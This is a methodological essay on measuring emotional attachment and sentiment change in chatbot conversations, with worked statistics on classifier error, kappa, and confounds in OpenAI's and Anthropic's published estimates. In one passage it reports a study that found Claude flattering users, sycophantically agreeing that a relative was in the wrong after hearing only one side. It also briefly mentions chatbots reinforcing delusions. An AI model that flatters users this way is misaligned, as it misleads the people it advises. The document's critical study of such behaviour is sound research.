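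In an appendix, Phang and colleagues offer a correction. It estimates how likely the conversation would have been to count as positive if the classifier had seen only K of its messages, picked at random. K is the length of a standard conversation, which the researcher chooses. Let N be the number of messages that the classifier judged and m the number it marked "yes". If N is smaller than K, the score is 1 when m is above zero and 0 otherwise. If N is at least K,

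adjusted score = 1 − C(N − m, K) / C(N, K),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways of choosing b items from a. The fraction is the chance that a random selection of K messages contains none of the positive ones.

With K = 5, a 5-message conversation with one positive message scores 1. A 50-message conversation scores 0.1 with one positive message and 0.42 with five. Conversations without any cue now score 0.049 on average, whether they have 5 messages or 50. The adjustment makes errors affect long and short conversations equally, but it does not remove them.

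The drawback is that a real cue counts for less in a long conversation. This is reasonable for pet names, because their density is a fair measure of how a conversation went. It would be a bad way to count suicide threats, since one such message matters however long the conversation is.

When Phang and colleagues applied the adjustment to their trial, the pattern across light and heavy users stayed much the same, although the heaviest users scored relatively lower. They still report unadjusted scores by default because those are simpler to interpret. A companion paper on the trial reports the share of messages that contain a cue, which also keeps length alone from raising the score.

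### Rare patterns and false alarms

Many of the patterns that most worry developers are rare, and even a very accurate classifier does poorly on them. Three terms describe a classifier's accuracy. *Sensitivity*, also called recall, is the share of real cases that it flags. *Specificity* is the share of conversations without the pattern that it does not flag. *Precision* is the share of flagged conversations that are real cases.

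Suppose a pattern occurs in 1 of 1,300 conversations, and a classifier has a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a specificity of 99.9 per cent. Among 1.3 million conversations there are 1,000 real cases, and the classifier finds 900 of them. It also wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the remaining 1,299,000, which is 1,299 conversations. Of the 2,199 flagged conversations, 900 are real cases, so the precision is about 41 per cent. The table shows how strongly precision depends on specificity.

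| Specificity | Real cases flagged | False alarms | Precision | Apparent frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 900 | 12,990 | 6.5% | 1 in 94 |
| 99.9% | 900 | 1,299 | 41% | 1 in 591 |
| 99.99% | 900 | 130 | 87% | 1 in 1,262 |

A validation set can hide this problem because researchers often add many positive examples to avoid having almost none. If half of the examples are positive, the classifier in the middle row has a precision of 99.9 per cent on the test but 41 per cent in actual use. A published precision figure is therefore of little use unless the reader knows how common the pattern was in the test data.

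In a footnote to *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI compares the difficulty of detecting unsafe conversations to that of testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. It accepts some false positives in order to detect a useful share of these conversations.

### Correcting a rate for known errors

A researcher who knows a classifier's error rates can correct the total without knowing which labels are wrong. Let p be the true share of conversations with the pattern, q the share that the classifier flags, and Se and Sp its sensitivity and specificity. The flagged share consists of real cases found plus false alarms:

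q = p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp).

Solving for p gives

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

In the example, q is 2,199 out of 1.3 million, or about 0.169 per cent. The formula gives the correct answer of 0.077 per cent, or 1 in 1,300.

The researcher can only estimate the specificity. Suppose she hand-checked 10,000 conversations without the pattern, far more than most studies have, and found 10 false alarms. Her estimated false-alarm rate is 0.1 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.05 to 0.18 per cent. With the lower figure, the corrected frequency is about 1 in 740. With the higher figure, the formula gives a negative number, so even with this many checks the data are compatible with the pattern never occurring.

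For something this rare, checking the flagged conversations directly is better. If readers examine a random 400 of them and confirm 164, the precision is 41 per cent, give or take about 5 points. At that precision, the true cases among all flagged conversations make up roughly 1 in 1,440 of all conversations. This figure is a minimum because it leaves out the cases the classifier missed. Those are hard to find, since only about 1 in 13,000 unflagged conversations in this example contains one. A looser version of the classifier can help by selecting the most likely candidates for people to read.

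Someone has to read the conversations to check the labels, so they have to come from users who have agreed to this. If the pattern is twice as common among these volunteers as among everyone else, the classifier's precision will be higher in the sample than in ordinary traffic, even if its sensitivity and specificity are the same in both.

Measuring a change can be easier than measuring a level. If the error rates are the same on two dates, subtracting one flagged share from the other gives

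q₂ − q₁ = (p₂ − p₁) × (Se + Sp − 1).

Most of the distortion from false alarms disappears, and in the example the measured change is about 90 per cent of the true one. But this works only if the error rates stay constant. If specificity falls from 99.9 to 99.8 per cent between April and May, the flagged share will rise by 59 per cent even though users' behaviour hasn't changed.

### Checking the labels, in order

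**Labelling should start with a written definition**, because every later check compares the labels with it. The definition should state what counts and what does not, with examples of borderline cases like the ones in OpenAI's question about the assistant's wishes. It should also describe something visible in text. V1's loneliness classifier looks for language that suggests isolation, which meets this requirement, but because of its name, readers may treat the result as a count of lonely people.

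**Several people should label the same sample separately, without seeing the classifier's answers.** Another language model is a poor replacement for them. *Rethinking Emotion Annotations in the Era of Large Language Models* (2024) reports differences between how people and GPT-4 perceive emotion, and recommends keeping human judgment in the process. It also finds GPT-4 useful for flagging doubtful human labels and reducing the annotators' workload. Human raters can also misjudge what the writer felt, so the researcher can ask the writers, if they are available, to label their own messages.

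The sample needs enough real cases to measure sensitivity accurately. With 100 cases, researchers can estimate a sensitivity of 90 per cent to within about 6 points either way. If a pattern occurs once in 1,300 conversations, a random sample would need 130,000 conversations to include 100 cases, so researchers usually have to search for cases deliberately and then adjust their calculations for having done so.

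**Measure agreement beyond chance.** Suppose two people each mark 50 of 1,000 messages as affectionate, and only 20 of those messages are the same. They agree on 940 messages out of 1,000, which sounds excellent, although more than half of the messages that one rater marked did not seem affectionate to the other. If each had marked 50 messages at random, they would still have agreed 90.5 per cent of the time, because both would have said "no" to nearly everything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

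κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Here κ is (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Other measures, such as Fleiss' kappa, handle more than two raters. If people agree this poorly, the researcher should rewrite the definition before testing any classifier. Once they do agree, it is fair to expect the classifier to agree with each person about as well as the people agree with one another.

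**Each language and conversation length should be tested separately.** Phang and colleagues analysed only English conversations, and their heavy-user sample included only people with more than 80 per cent of their conversations in English, so their results don't show how V1 performs in Hindi or Portuguese. Usage also varies within English. A Yorkshire user who types "cheers, love" is probably not expressing attachment. Long conversations need their own error rates for the reasons above. A model that reads a whole conversation at once may also make the opposite error and miss a single cue among fifty messages.

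**Keeping the classifier fixed.** Phang and colleagues point out that performance depends on which language model runs the prompts. A researcher who follows users for months should therefore record the model version, prompt and settings, and keep them unchanged. If the model is withdrawn during the study, she can run the old and new versions on the same conversations and measure the difference. That requires the text of the conversations, which Phang and colleagues did not store. Keeping a small set of conversations from consenting users for the whole study would make the comparison possible.

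### OpenAI's estimates of emotional reliance

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's active users and 0.03 per cent of messages "indicate potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment to ChatGPT". It said these conversations were hard to detect and measure, and that its estimates might change materially as its methods improved.

OpenAI defines emotional reliance more strictly than the phrase suggests. Its guide for identifying such conversations separates healthy engagement from concerning use, such as exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of real-world relationships, well-being or obligations. Even when a user calls ChatGPT her only friend, the message can rarely show that she has stopped seeing the friends she had.

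The same product looks very different under a broader definition. Faisal (2026), in *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals*, relays a New York Times report that about 15 per cent of ChatGPT conversations seek life advice, nearly half of them about relationships and other interpersonal problems. Many of these would probably get a yes on V1's question about sharing personal problems. The quarrel with the brother would count as life advice, but not as emotional reliance unless the woman wrote something much more unusual than "thanks".

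Gizmodo calculated that the 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users who were flagged is about 1.2 million people. ChatGPT handles about 18 billion messages a week, so the 0.03 per cent of messages flagged would be 5.4 million, or four or five for each flagged user. If the flags were random errors, they would be scattered over several million people, so this concentration is mildly reassuring. But OpenAI may have required more than one flagged message before it counted a user, and errors can also cluster, for example in the chats of someone writing a romance with the assistant's help.

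OpenAI did not publish the sensitivity or specificity of the labels with its estimates, so nobody outside the company can correct the estimates with the formula above. If the specificity were 99.97 per cent, false alarms alone could produce a rate of 0.03 per cent.

Most of the validation that OpenAI did publish concerns the assistant's replies. More than 170 clinicians helped with the work, and psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed over 1,800 replies to serious mental health situations. They agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71 to 77 per cent of the time, which the company calls fair reliability. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be between 0.42 and 0.54 if they approved half the replies, but between 0.09 and 0.28 if they approved 80 per cent. Agreement about replies also does not show that the clinicians would agree on which users are emotionally reliant.

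The same caution applies to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which includes a test named "emotional reliance". A language model grades replies to difficult prompts, and the score is the share of replies with no content that OpenAI's policies forbid. The score rose from 0.507 for the August 2025 version of GPT-5 to 0.976 for the October version. OpenAI built the test around cases that its existing models handled badly, which partly explains the low starting score, and the company warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. The test measures how ChatGPT responds to attached users, so the improvement does not show whether fewer users were attached afterwards.

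OpenAI's 2026 publications have moved towards detecting danger as it develops. In February, *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced tests that simulate long conversations about mental health. It also gave a new total of more than 900 million weekly users, but no new estimate of emotional reliance. In May, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced "safety summaries", short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next. Across more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. Such notes could in principle reveal a growing attachment that no single message shows, but OpenAI limits them to suicide, self-harm and harm to others.

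OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) is more open about labelling errors. Before releasing the model, the company had it rewrite the last reply in a sample of real conversations and labelled the results automatically. OpenAI says the labels may be imprecise, especially for rare behaviours, but can still indicate the direction of a change. To limit the effect of errors, it labelled simulated replies from the old and new models the same way and compared the rates. Forbidden replies about mental health fell from about 0.03 to 0.02 per cent. OpenAI called this statistically significant, though it used a lenient threshold of 0.1 and did not correct for testing many categories at once. The card's table of results on difficult prompts has no row for emotional reliance.

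The October 2025 figures thus appear to be OpenAI's latest public estimate of how many users are emotionally reliant on ChatGPT. The company said then that later measurements might not be directly comparable, because its tools would change. In an example from the July card, OpenAI had altered its simulation so much that it could not fairly check its forecasts for the previous model. If OpenAI later reports that 0.10 per cent of users show heightened attachment, readers will need to know how the old and new classifiers label the same conversations to tell whether anything has changed among the users.

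## Measuring mood change within a conversation

A company that compares users' moods across months may mistake a change in its classifier for a change in mood. Comparing the start and end of a single conversation avoids this problem, because the same classifier can rate both on the same day. Anthropic did this in its June 2025 study of people who turn to Claude for advice or comfort. On average, their messages became slightly more positive by the end of a conversation, which the company took as a sign that Claude does not make negative feelings worse.

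### The conversations in the sample

Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) describes a study that began with a random sample of 4,459,238 conversations held on Claude's free and Pro plans between 6 and 18 April 2025. Clio then labelled the conversations.

One classifier removed conversations whose main purpose was to produce content, such as blog posts, translations or stories. In an early trial on WildChat, a large share of the sample was such requests, including some for advertisements for coaching businesses. A second classifier then detected *affective conversations*, which are personal exchanges that someone starts out of an emotional or psychological need. The six kinds were interpersonal advice, coaching, counselling, companionship, romantic roleplay and sexual roleplay, and a conversation could be of several kinds. Roleplay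 counted only if the user had sent at least four messages.

This left 131,484 conversations, or 2.9 per cent of the sample. The conversation about the quarrel with the brother would probably have been kept as interpersonal advice. Claude's draft message to him would not have excluded it, because the first prompt lists help with a personal letter to a friend among the conversations to keep.

To see what the categories missed, Anthropic had Claude judge separately whether each of 116,015 conversations was emotionally important to the user. Of those that were, 86 per cent fell into at least one category. The rest often involved medical questions, dream interpretation or poetry, which Anthropic deliberately left out because it regards them as requests for information. Leaving out the medical questions is debatable. Someone who asks at two in the morning what a lump might be wants information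 but is also frightened, so her conversation might belong in a study of mood.

The sentiment analysis left out roleplay, which made up less than 0.1 per cent of all conversations, and any conversation with fewer than six user messages. Anthropic wanted enough text to judge a change, and six is also the smallest number at which the first three messages and the last three do not overlap. The company does not say how many conversations met this minimum. The rule excludes conversations that users ended early, including those they left because they disliked Claude's first answer.

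### How the score works

A small language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, rated the user's expressed sentiment on five steps, and Anthropic converted each step to a number:

| Rating | Score |
|---|---|
| Very negative | −1 |
| Negative | −0.5 |
| Neutral | 0 |
| Positive | +0.5 |
| Very positive | +1 |

The change is the score for the last three user messages minus the score for the first three. A conversation that goes from negative to neutral scores +0.5, and the largest possible change is 2 in either direction. Messages in between are unrated. In a conversation with 50 user messages, this excludes 44, so a person could become severely distressed and recover in the middle without affecting the score.

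Under the prompt, the model is supposed to ignore the subject and rate only the emotion the words express. Joy, relief and peace count as positive, while sadness, pain and anger count as negative. One of the prompt's examples is "I feel such peace thinking about death", which the model should rate as positive. This measures tone consistently, but a clinician would find the sentence alarming. Anyone using the score to monitor safety would need a second classifier for what people are talking about.

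The model must label a passage neutral if it contains no clear sign of emotion. A user who starts with "I'm so upset" and ends with "should I send it tonight or tomorrow?" can therefore gain half a point without expressing any happiness. The model could reasonably label "thanks, that helps" neutral or positive, because the prompt's list of positive signs doesn't include gratitude.

The prompt leaves out whether a passage comes from the start or the end of the conversation, so it gives the model no cue to rate later passages as more positive, though a goodbye may reveal the position. Anthropic ran the model with a little randomness so that a retry would differ if the first output was in the wrong format. The same passage may therefore get different ratings on different runs, but these differences largely cancel out over thousands of conversations.

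The prompt in the appendix has a single space for text, and Anthropic does not say whether it entered each set of three messages together or one at a time. Suppose the woman's first three messages would separately rate as very negative, negative and neutral, and her last three as neutral, neutral and positive. The averages are −0.5 and about +0.17, so the change is about +0.67. If the model reads each set as one passage, it might rate the first very negative because of her fury and the last positive because of her thanks, a change of +1.5. Anyone repeating the study has to choose between these methods, and the results may not be comparable with Anthropic's.

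### What a small average can hide

Suppose 20 per cent of conversations rise by one step, 10 per cent fall by one step and 70 per cent stay the same. The average change is

0.20 × 0.5 − 0.10 × 0.5 = +0.05,

or a tenth of one step. Very different groups of conversations can have the same average, as these invented figures show.

| | Rise | Fall | No change | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly stable | 20% by 0.5 | 10% by 0.5 | 70% | +0.05 |
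| Evenly split | 55% by 0.5 | 45% by 0.5 | none | +0.05 |
| A harmed minority | 40% by 0.5 | 10% by 1.5 | 50% | +0.05 |

In the last row, one conversation in ten drops three steps, for example from positive to very negative. A developer would want to know this even though the average went up. Researchers should therefore publish the whole distribution along with the average, as Anthropic did.

A large sample can also make a tiny change statistically significant. With 10,000 conversations like those in the first row, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 0.045 to 0.055. The rise would then be very unlikely to be due to chance, but it would still be only a tenth of a step. The interval accounts only for sampling error and assumes that the classifier rates the start and end of a conversation equally well.

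### Testing the labels

Anthropic's researchers checked some of their labels against human judgment, using conversations that users had chosen to share, for example by submitting feedback. Three people first labelled 11 conversations and settled their disagreements, then labelled 100 independently. Claude agreed with them 93.9 per cent of the time on whether a conversation was content creation, 89.8 per cent on whether Claude had pushed back against the user, and 84.3 per cent on the type of affective conversation.

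These agreement figures are less impressive for rare labels. Anthropic found pushback in fewer than 10 per cent of supportive conversations, so a program that always answered "no" would agree with those labels more than 90 per cent of the time. The shared conversations may have contained more pushback than usual, but the company doesn't report a kappa or how common pushback was in the test.

This exercise did not cover sentiment. For that, Anthropic mainly relied on three public collections of labelled text and took 1,000 examples from each.

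| Test | Possible answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | Positive, negative | 92.4% |
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST-2) | Positive, negative | 84.1% |
| TweetEval, posts from Twitter | Positive, neutral, negative | 67.6% |

The first two tests have no neutral category, so Anthropic counted the model's "neutral" ratings as positive. On the film reviews, these made up 11.6 per cent of all ratings. These two tests cannot show whether the model can tell neutral from positive, which in the quarrel means telling whether someone leaves composed or content. TweetEval does test this, and the model was wrong about a third of the time there. None of the three tests measures whether the model can tell "negative" from "very negative", although that difference is a full step on the study's scale.

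Anthropic describes 67.6 per cent as approaching the best published result of 73.4, but the two numbers measure different things. *TweetEval* (Barbieri, Camacho-Collados and colleagues, 2020) scores sentiment by macro-averaged recall, which is the average of the shares of positive, neutral and negative posts that a program labels correctly. *Fine-tuning multilingual language models in Twitter/X sentiment analysis* (2024) confirms that 73.4 is the macro-averaged recall of a model called BERTweet, and lists another model at 73.7.

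Suppose a test contains 600 neutral posts, 300 negative and 100 positive, and a program labels 80, 60 and 40 per cent of them correctly, respectively. Its accuracy is 70 per cent because it does best on the largest group, but its macro-averaged recall, the average of those three percentages, is 60 per cent. Anthropic's model might score higher or lower than 67.6 on the usual measure, so it is unclear how close it came to the record.

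The public labels usually record whether the writer likes something, while the prompt is about the emotion in the language, so a mismatch between the model's answer and the label is not always the model's error. A reviewer who writes that a film left her sobbing for an hour may be praising it. Anthropic examined the disagreements and attributed most of them to this difference. That is plausible, but it makes the tests weaker evidence of how well the model judges tone, whether or not its answers match the labels.

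### From accurate labels to accurate changes

The study needs two labels for every conversation, one at the start and one at the end. If the model were also right 67.6 per cent of the time on chat messages, and its errors at the two ends were independent, both labels would be right in only 46 per cent of conversations. This is a serious problem for measuring how one person's tone changed, but much less of a problem for measuring the average change, as long as the error rates are the same at both ends.

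Anthropic concludes that the labels are safe to use as a comparative indicator of changes within conversations, but this assumes that error rates are the same at the start and end of a conversation. Suppose the model rates 10 per cent of closing passages one step too high because it misclassifies politeness as happiness, but doesn't do this with opening passages. The average then rises by 0.05, as much as in the worked example, even if nobody's tone has changed. Gathering more conversations would not remove this bias. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) cites a proof that errors related to the variable under study will bias the result, however small they are on average. Here that variable is the position in the conversation.

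Such errors are likely because people open and close conversations with stock phrases. In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, one customer's message began with "Hello" and asked why a payment feature was not working. Human raters marked it as mildly negative, but the language model classified it as neutral, apparently because of the greeting. If Claude's users behave similarly, greetings would make openings look less unhappy than they are, while thanks could make endings look happier than they are. Nobody knows which effect is larger in Anthropic's data.

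The Alibaba study also ran a more relevant test, comparing the model's ratings with human ones on the company's own chats, with 500 cases for each measure. Agreement was 91 per cent for customers' initial sentiment and 87 per cent for a second rating of customer sentiment. This is better evidence for customer-service chats than a test on film reviews, but it does not test the difference between two ratings either.

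For a study like Anthropic's, people should rate the opening and closing passages of conversations that users have agreed to share. They should use the same five steps and see the passages in random order, without being told which are openings and which are closings. The researcher can then compare the average change in people's ratings with the average change in the model's. If the change measured by people and by the model differed by one step in 30 per cent of conversations, the researcher could use 100 conversations to estimate the model's bias to within about 0.05 either way. That is too imprecise if the effect is 0.05. Estimating the bias to within 0.01 would take nearly 2,900 conversations.

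### The result

Anthropic reports that coaching, counselling, companionship and interpersonal advice conversations typically end "slightly more positively than they began". It plots the average change for each type of conversation with 95 per cent confidence intervals but does not state the averages in the text, so the +0.05 in the example above is only an illustration.

The text describes a distribution with a single peak, centred near zero. No change was the most common outcome, positive shifts slightly outweighed negative ones, and large swings in either direction were uncommon. This looks much more like the "mostly stable" row of the table than the other two rows.

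Sentiment rose on average, but "typically" would be accurate only if more than half of the conversations became more positive, which Anthropic does not claim. It reports that a plurality were unchanged, meaning that these conversations outnumber those at any other single value but may not be a majority. Some of them may also have changed a little, since someone can go from rather annoyed to mildly annoyed and be rated "negative" both times.

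The four types of conversation overlap, so the agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems. Interpersonal advice included most of the conversations in each of the other three categories, so a single conversation can raise several averages. A few very active users do not explain the agreement, because the sample averaged at most 1.15 conversations per user in every category.

A single peak also does not rule out a small group of people who fared badly. If one conversation in 200 ended at least two steps lower, those 500 in every 100,000 would hardly be visible on a chart of all conversations. Developers who worry about such cases need to count them separately and find out what they have in common.

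### Does Claude reinforce negative feelings?

Anthropic writes in its summary of the findings that the rise suggests "Claude doesn't reinforce or amplify negative patterns". Further down, it makes the weaker claim that Claude generally avoids doing so, and calls the absence of clear negative spirals reassuring.

The study measured the language people used in single conversations, not their emotional states, so Anthropic makes no claim of lasting benefit and no causal claim about how people fared. Anthropic had no data on the same people over time, did no analysis by user, and had not studied whether pleasant conversations lead to emotional dependency. The results cover only text chats. Claude is also not primarily designed for emotional support, so companion apps may produce very different patterns.

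The lack of data on individual users is especially serious for a claim about spirals, because people can get worse between conversations. Suppose the woman returns two days after the first quarrel. On Monday her mood goes from negative to neutral, and on Wednesday from very negative to negative. Each conversation adds +0.5 to the results, although she began and ended Wednesday in a worse state than Monday. If she came back every night because only Claude could calm her down, the study would count each conversation as an improvement.

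A conversation can also do harm without changing the score. Anthropic worries that a chatbot that seldom disagrees could entrench the view a person arrives with. Someone who begins in despair and ends in deeper despair may be rated "very negative" both times, since the scale goes no lower, and the conversation would count as unchanged. The study's most common result, no change, is therefore consistent with many harmless conversations but also with some harmful ones.

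Reinforcement may even raise the score. Anthropic's later study, *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), looked for sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear instead of giving them an honest view. An automated classifier found it in 9 per cent of about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026, and in 25 per cent of those about relationships. Claude often did this by agreeing that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side. If Claude tells the woman that her brother is selfish, she may well sign off more cheerfully, and a sentiment classifier would record an improvement. The 2026 study covered different conversations with newer models, so the 25 per cent does not apply directly to the 2025 sample. But it shows that a developer who wants to measure reinforcement should label what the assistant says as well as how the user sounds.

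The 2025 study also did not examine whether Claude reinforces delusions or conspiracy theories, or what happens to people with extreme patterns of use. Anthropic says delusions need separate study, and *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) is one later study of them. Tone would be a poor measure of harm in such cases, because a man who believes that he and Claude have overturned physics may sound overjoyed throughout. The reassuring result therefore concerns ordinary supportive conversations, where severe harm was probably least likely.

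Press coverage dropped some of this caution. Axios' *How Claude became an emotional support bot* opened by reporting that people "tend to grow more positive" as they talk to Claude, a claim about people rather than their wording. Further down, the article noted that the researchers considered the results preliminary and expressed sentiment a limited measure. It also quoted the physician Eric Topol, who wanted large, rigorous, longer trials because short-term relief is not the goal. The month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues supports his point, since the extra mood lift from a warmer chatbot shrank with repeated use while people's attachment to it persisted.

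### Later evidence on tone and feeling

A laboratory study gives some evidence that sentiment in chats is related to how people feel. In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (Heffner, Qin and colleagues, 2025), 334 people talked to a chatbot about set topics, such as gratitude or a time they felt depressed, for about five minutes each. Another 193 people wrote short journal entries on the same topics. A language model rated the sentiment of each message from 0 to 10, and participants reported how happy they were afterwards. People whose messages were more positive reported being happier. The chatbot group also reported being happier than the journal group, especially after unpleasant topics.

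This supports using sentiment as a rough sign of mood at the end of a chat. It does not show that a rise in sentiment measures a rise in mood, because participants did not report their happiness before each conversation. The conversations were also shorter than Anthropic's, averaging fewer than four exchanges.

Sentiment rose by 0.94 points per exchange when people talked about something unpleasant and fell by 0.37 when they talked about something pleasant. An average across all conversations therefore depends partly on what people came to discuss, and those who ask Claude for support often come with a problem. Researchers should at least report the change separately for conversations that began negative, neutral and positive, which Anthropic did not do in its published text.

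Anthropic's Oxford partners have since looked at Claude's side of the conversation as well. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reports their early results, in which people were more positive in conversations where Claude was warm. Warmth may cheer people up, or Claude may be warmer towards people who are already cheerful. Heffner and colleagues found that their chatbot's tone followed the user's but was more positive in 90 per cent of cases.

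## Why tone can improve when the person has not changed

People who text a crisis line tend to sound more positive as the conversation goes on, even when they say afterwards that they feel no better. In *Large-scale Analysis of Counseling Conversations*, Althoff, Clark and Leskovec (2016) studied 80,885 conversations between people in distress and 408 trained counsellors at a not-for-profit text service. After each conversation the service asked, "How are you feeling now? Better, same, or worse?", and 15,555 people replied. Texters' language started negative and became more positive, both among those who felt better and among those who felt the same or worse.

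The gap between the two groups widened during the conversations, so the wording held some information about how people felt. But a reader who saw only the rise in the second group would have thought those conversations had helped. Anthropic's study of Claude also found a rise but had no such question to check the rise against.

A researcher who finds that tone improves should first check whether the classifier is biased toward rating later passages as more positive. She can have it label the same passages twice, once with their position visible and once in random order with their position hidden. If the rise is larger when position is visible, the difference comes from this bias.

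Ye and colleagues had two people check their program's ratings without knowing which message in a pair had come first. The program's ratings of the change between messages matched theirs at 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement. The typical error was 1.25 points on the ten-point scale, compared with 0.97 for a single message, because a change includes the errors of two ratings. These errors are far smaller than the average rise in ratings with their structured chatbot, so the tone of the messages almost certainly did improve. The students' mood barely changed, so something other than mood must explain most of the improvement.

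### People describe the problem first

Someone who wants help has to explain what is wrong first. The conversation then usually turns to what to do about it, and the messages become more neutral. A woman who quarrelled with her brother may still be furious while she and the assistant discuss whether to write to him tonight or tomorrow.

On Anthropic's scale, where one step is 0.5, this can easily produce a visible rise even if nobody feels better. If 40 per cent of conversations open with a complaint rated "negative", and half of those end on practical details rated "neutral", the average rises by 0.40 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.10.

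The size of the rise also depends on where the opening passage comes. Fu, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Heterogeneity in Sentiment Changes in Text-Based Counseling*, examined 6,207 first-time sessions with human counsellors at Open Up, a free service for young people in Hong Kong. GPT-4 labelled each of the help-seekers' messages as positive, neutral or negative. The researchers divided every session into five equal parts, averaged the labels in each part, and used a statistical model to group sessions with similar curves. Sentiment fell before it recovered in 63 per cent of sessions, improved steadily in 19 per cent and deteriorated in 18 per cent.

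The early fall in tone may be largely due to how people start a chat. Open Up's users often begin with a greeting or their age, which the labelling rules treat as neutral, and then describe their problem. Crisis chats in Australia show a similar pattern. *Changes in Mental State for Help-Seekers of Lifeline Australia's Online Chat Service* divided conversations into nine overlapping windows and found that negative language increased slightly from the first to the second, then decreased in the rest.

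If the five parts of a session score −0.1, −0.5, −0.4, −0.2 and −0.1, tone is unchanged from the first part to the last but rises by 0.4 from the second part to the last. Chatbot users may skip the pleasantries and begin with their problem, so their conversations would start at the equivalent of the second part and show the rise. Anyone comparing a chatbot with human counsellors should therefore start both measurements at the message where the person first describes the problem.

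Practical chats are a useful comparison because they can follow the same pattern. A man whose spreadsheet formula keeps failing also starts with a complaint and ends with a detail or a word of thanks. If sentiment rises by 0.08 in practical chats and 0.10 in supportive ones, only the extra 0.02 might reflect something specific to emotional support. This is a strict test, because a working formula brings real relief too. The researcher can also use a second classifier to label each message's purpose, such as describing a problem, asking a question or making a plan, and then compare only messages of the same kind. If people's descriptions of the problem sound as unhappy late in the conversation as they did early on, the overall rise probably came from the shift to other kinds of messages.

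In some settings, people move to more difficult subjects as they talk. Fu and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 psychotherapy sessions in which clients' language became more negative within each session but more positive from one session to the next. Judged by sentiment, each of those sessions would look like a failure, although the clients may have been working on the problems that brought them to therapy.

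### People say thank you

Even a perfect classifier would label a goodbye such as "Thank you, you've been so kind" as positive. *Large-scale Analysis of Counseling Conversations* attributes the jump in positive tone at the end of crisis conversations to norms such as thanking the counsellor for listening, which people follow even if they don't feel better. Fu and colleagues' labelling rules count gratitude as positive.

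If a closing thank-you raises the final passage's rating by one step in 10 per cent of conversations, the average rises by 0.05, just as it would with misread politeness. This assumes that the model rates the last three messages together and that the thank-you determines the rating. If the model rates each message separately and the researcher averages the ratings, raising one message by a step raises the passage by only a third of a step. The thank-you would then have to raise a message's rating in 30 per cent of conversations to add the same 0.05.

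The simplest test is to drop the user's final message and recalculate the change. For a measure like Anthropic's, this raises the minimum conversation length from six user messages to seven. A narrower version removes only the thanks, so "Thanks so much, I can finally sleep" becomes "I can finally sleep".

Leaving out the thanks and leaving out the whole final message measure slightly different things. Suppose tone rises by 0.08 with all the messages, 0.05 without the thanks and 0.03 without the final message. The thanks account for 0.03 of the rise, and the rest of the final message accounts for another 0.02. Some of that 0.02 may be real relief, since people often say at the end that they feel better, so dropping the whole message probably removes too much.

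### Bad moments pass

People tend to look for support when they feel worse than usual, and most will later feel closer to normal whatever they do in the meantime. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually low or high measurement to be followed by one nearer the average.

The expected size is easy to calculate. Take a man whose messages usually score +0.1 and who starts today's conversation at −0.4. Let the correlation between scores at the start and end of a conversation be 0.6, where 1 would mean that the starting score determined the later one exactly. If the scores have the same average and spread at both moments,

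expected later score = usual score + correlation × (starting score − usual score)

= 0.1 + 0.6 × (−0.5) = −0.2.

With a correlation of 0.6, his tone score is expected to rise by 0.2 without any help. The expected rise would be 0.05 with a correlation of 0.9 and 0.35 with a correlation of 0.3. If a quarter of the users in a study start as low as he does and the rest start at their usual level, the average score is expected to rise by 0.05 with a correlation of 0.6.

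Part of the improvement in tone comes from rating errors. If a classifier scores the opening of a conversation too low, it probably won't repeat the error at the end, so the score rises. The rest comes from real but temporary feelings, such as anger that cools in half an hour. The person does feel better, but the assistant may not be the cause.

If people started conversations at random moments, these movements would cancel out, because some would start unusually high and drift down. They don't cancel in a sample chosen for emotional need, like Anthropic's, or when a researcher sorts conversations by how they began. Sorting is still worth doing, but conversations that began negative will tend to rise and those that began positive will tend to fall, even if the assistant has no effect. That may explain some of the pattern in the laboratory study by Heffner and colleagues, where sentiment rose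 during talk about unpleasant topics and fell during talk about pleasant ones.

Researchers can partly correct for rating errors by using the first message only to select conversations that began negative, and measuring the change from the second message onwards. If errors on different messages are independent, an error in rating the first message then can't inflate the measured change.

Temporary feelings are harder to deal with. She could estimate each person's usual tone from their other conversations and check whether the rise is larger than the formula predicts. That requires labels linked to accounts and several conversations per person, which Anthropic's sample generally lacked. The best comparison is a group of similar people who start equally low and don't use the chatbot.

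Besides two chatbot groups, the trial by Ye and colleagues had a comparison group of only 15 students, who practised the same mindfulness skills using web pages with text and videos. Their self-reported mood rose by an average of 0.31 points per session, which falls between the averages for the two chatbots. The structured chatbot did not differ significantly from the web pages. Mood can therefore rise this much without a conversation, whether because the web pages helped or because the students recovered by themselves.

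### Unhappy users leave

Anthropic's six-message minimum matters most if people quit more often when a conversation is going badly, because the conversations that remain then look better than the full set.

Imagine 1,000 conversations in which half the users would improve by 0.2 if they stayed and half would get worse by 0.2, so that the true average change is zero. Before the sixth message, 100 of the improving users and 300 of the worsening users leave. Among the 600 who remain, the average change is

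(400 × 0.2 − 200 × 0.2) / 600 = +0.07.

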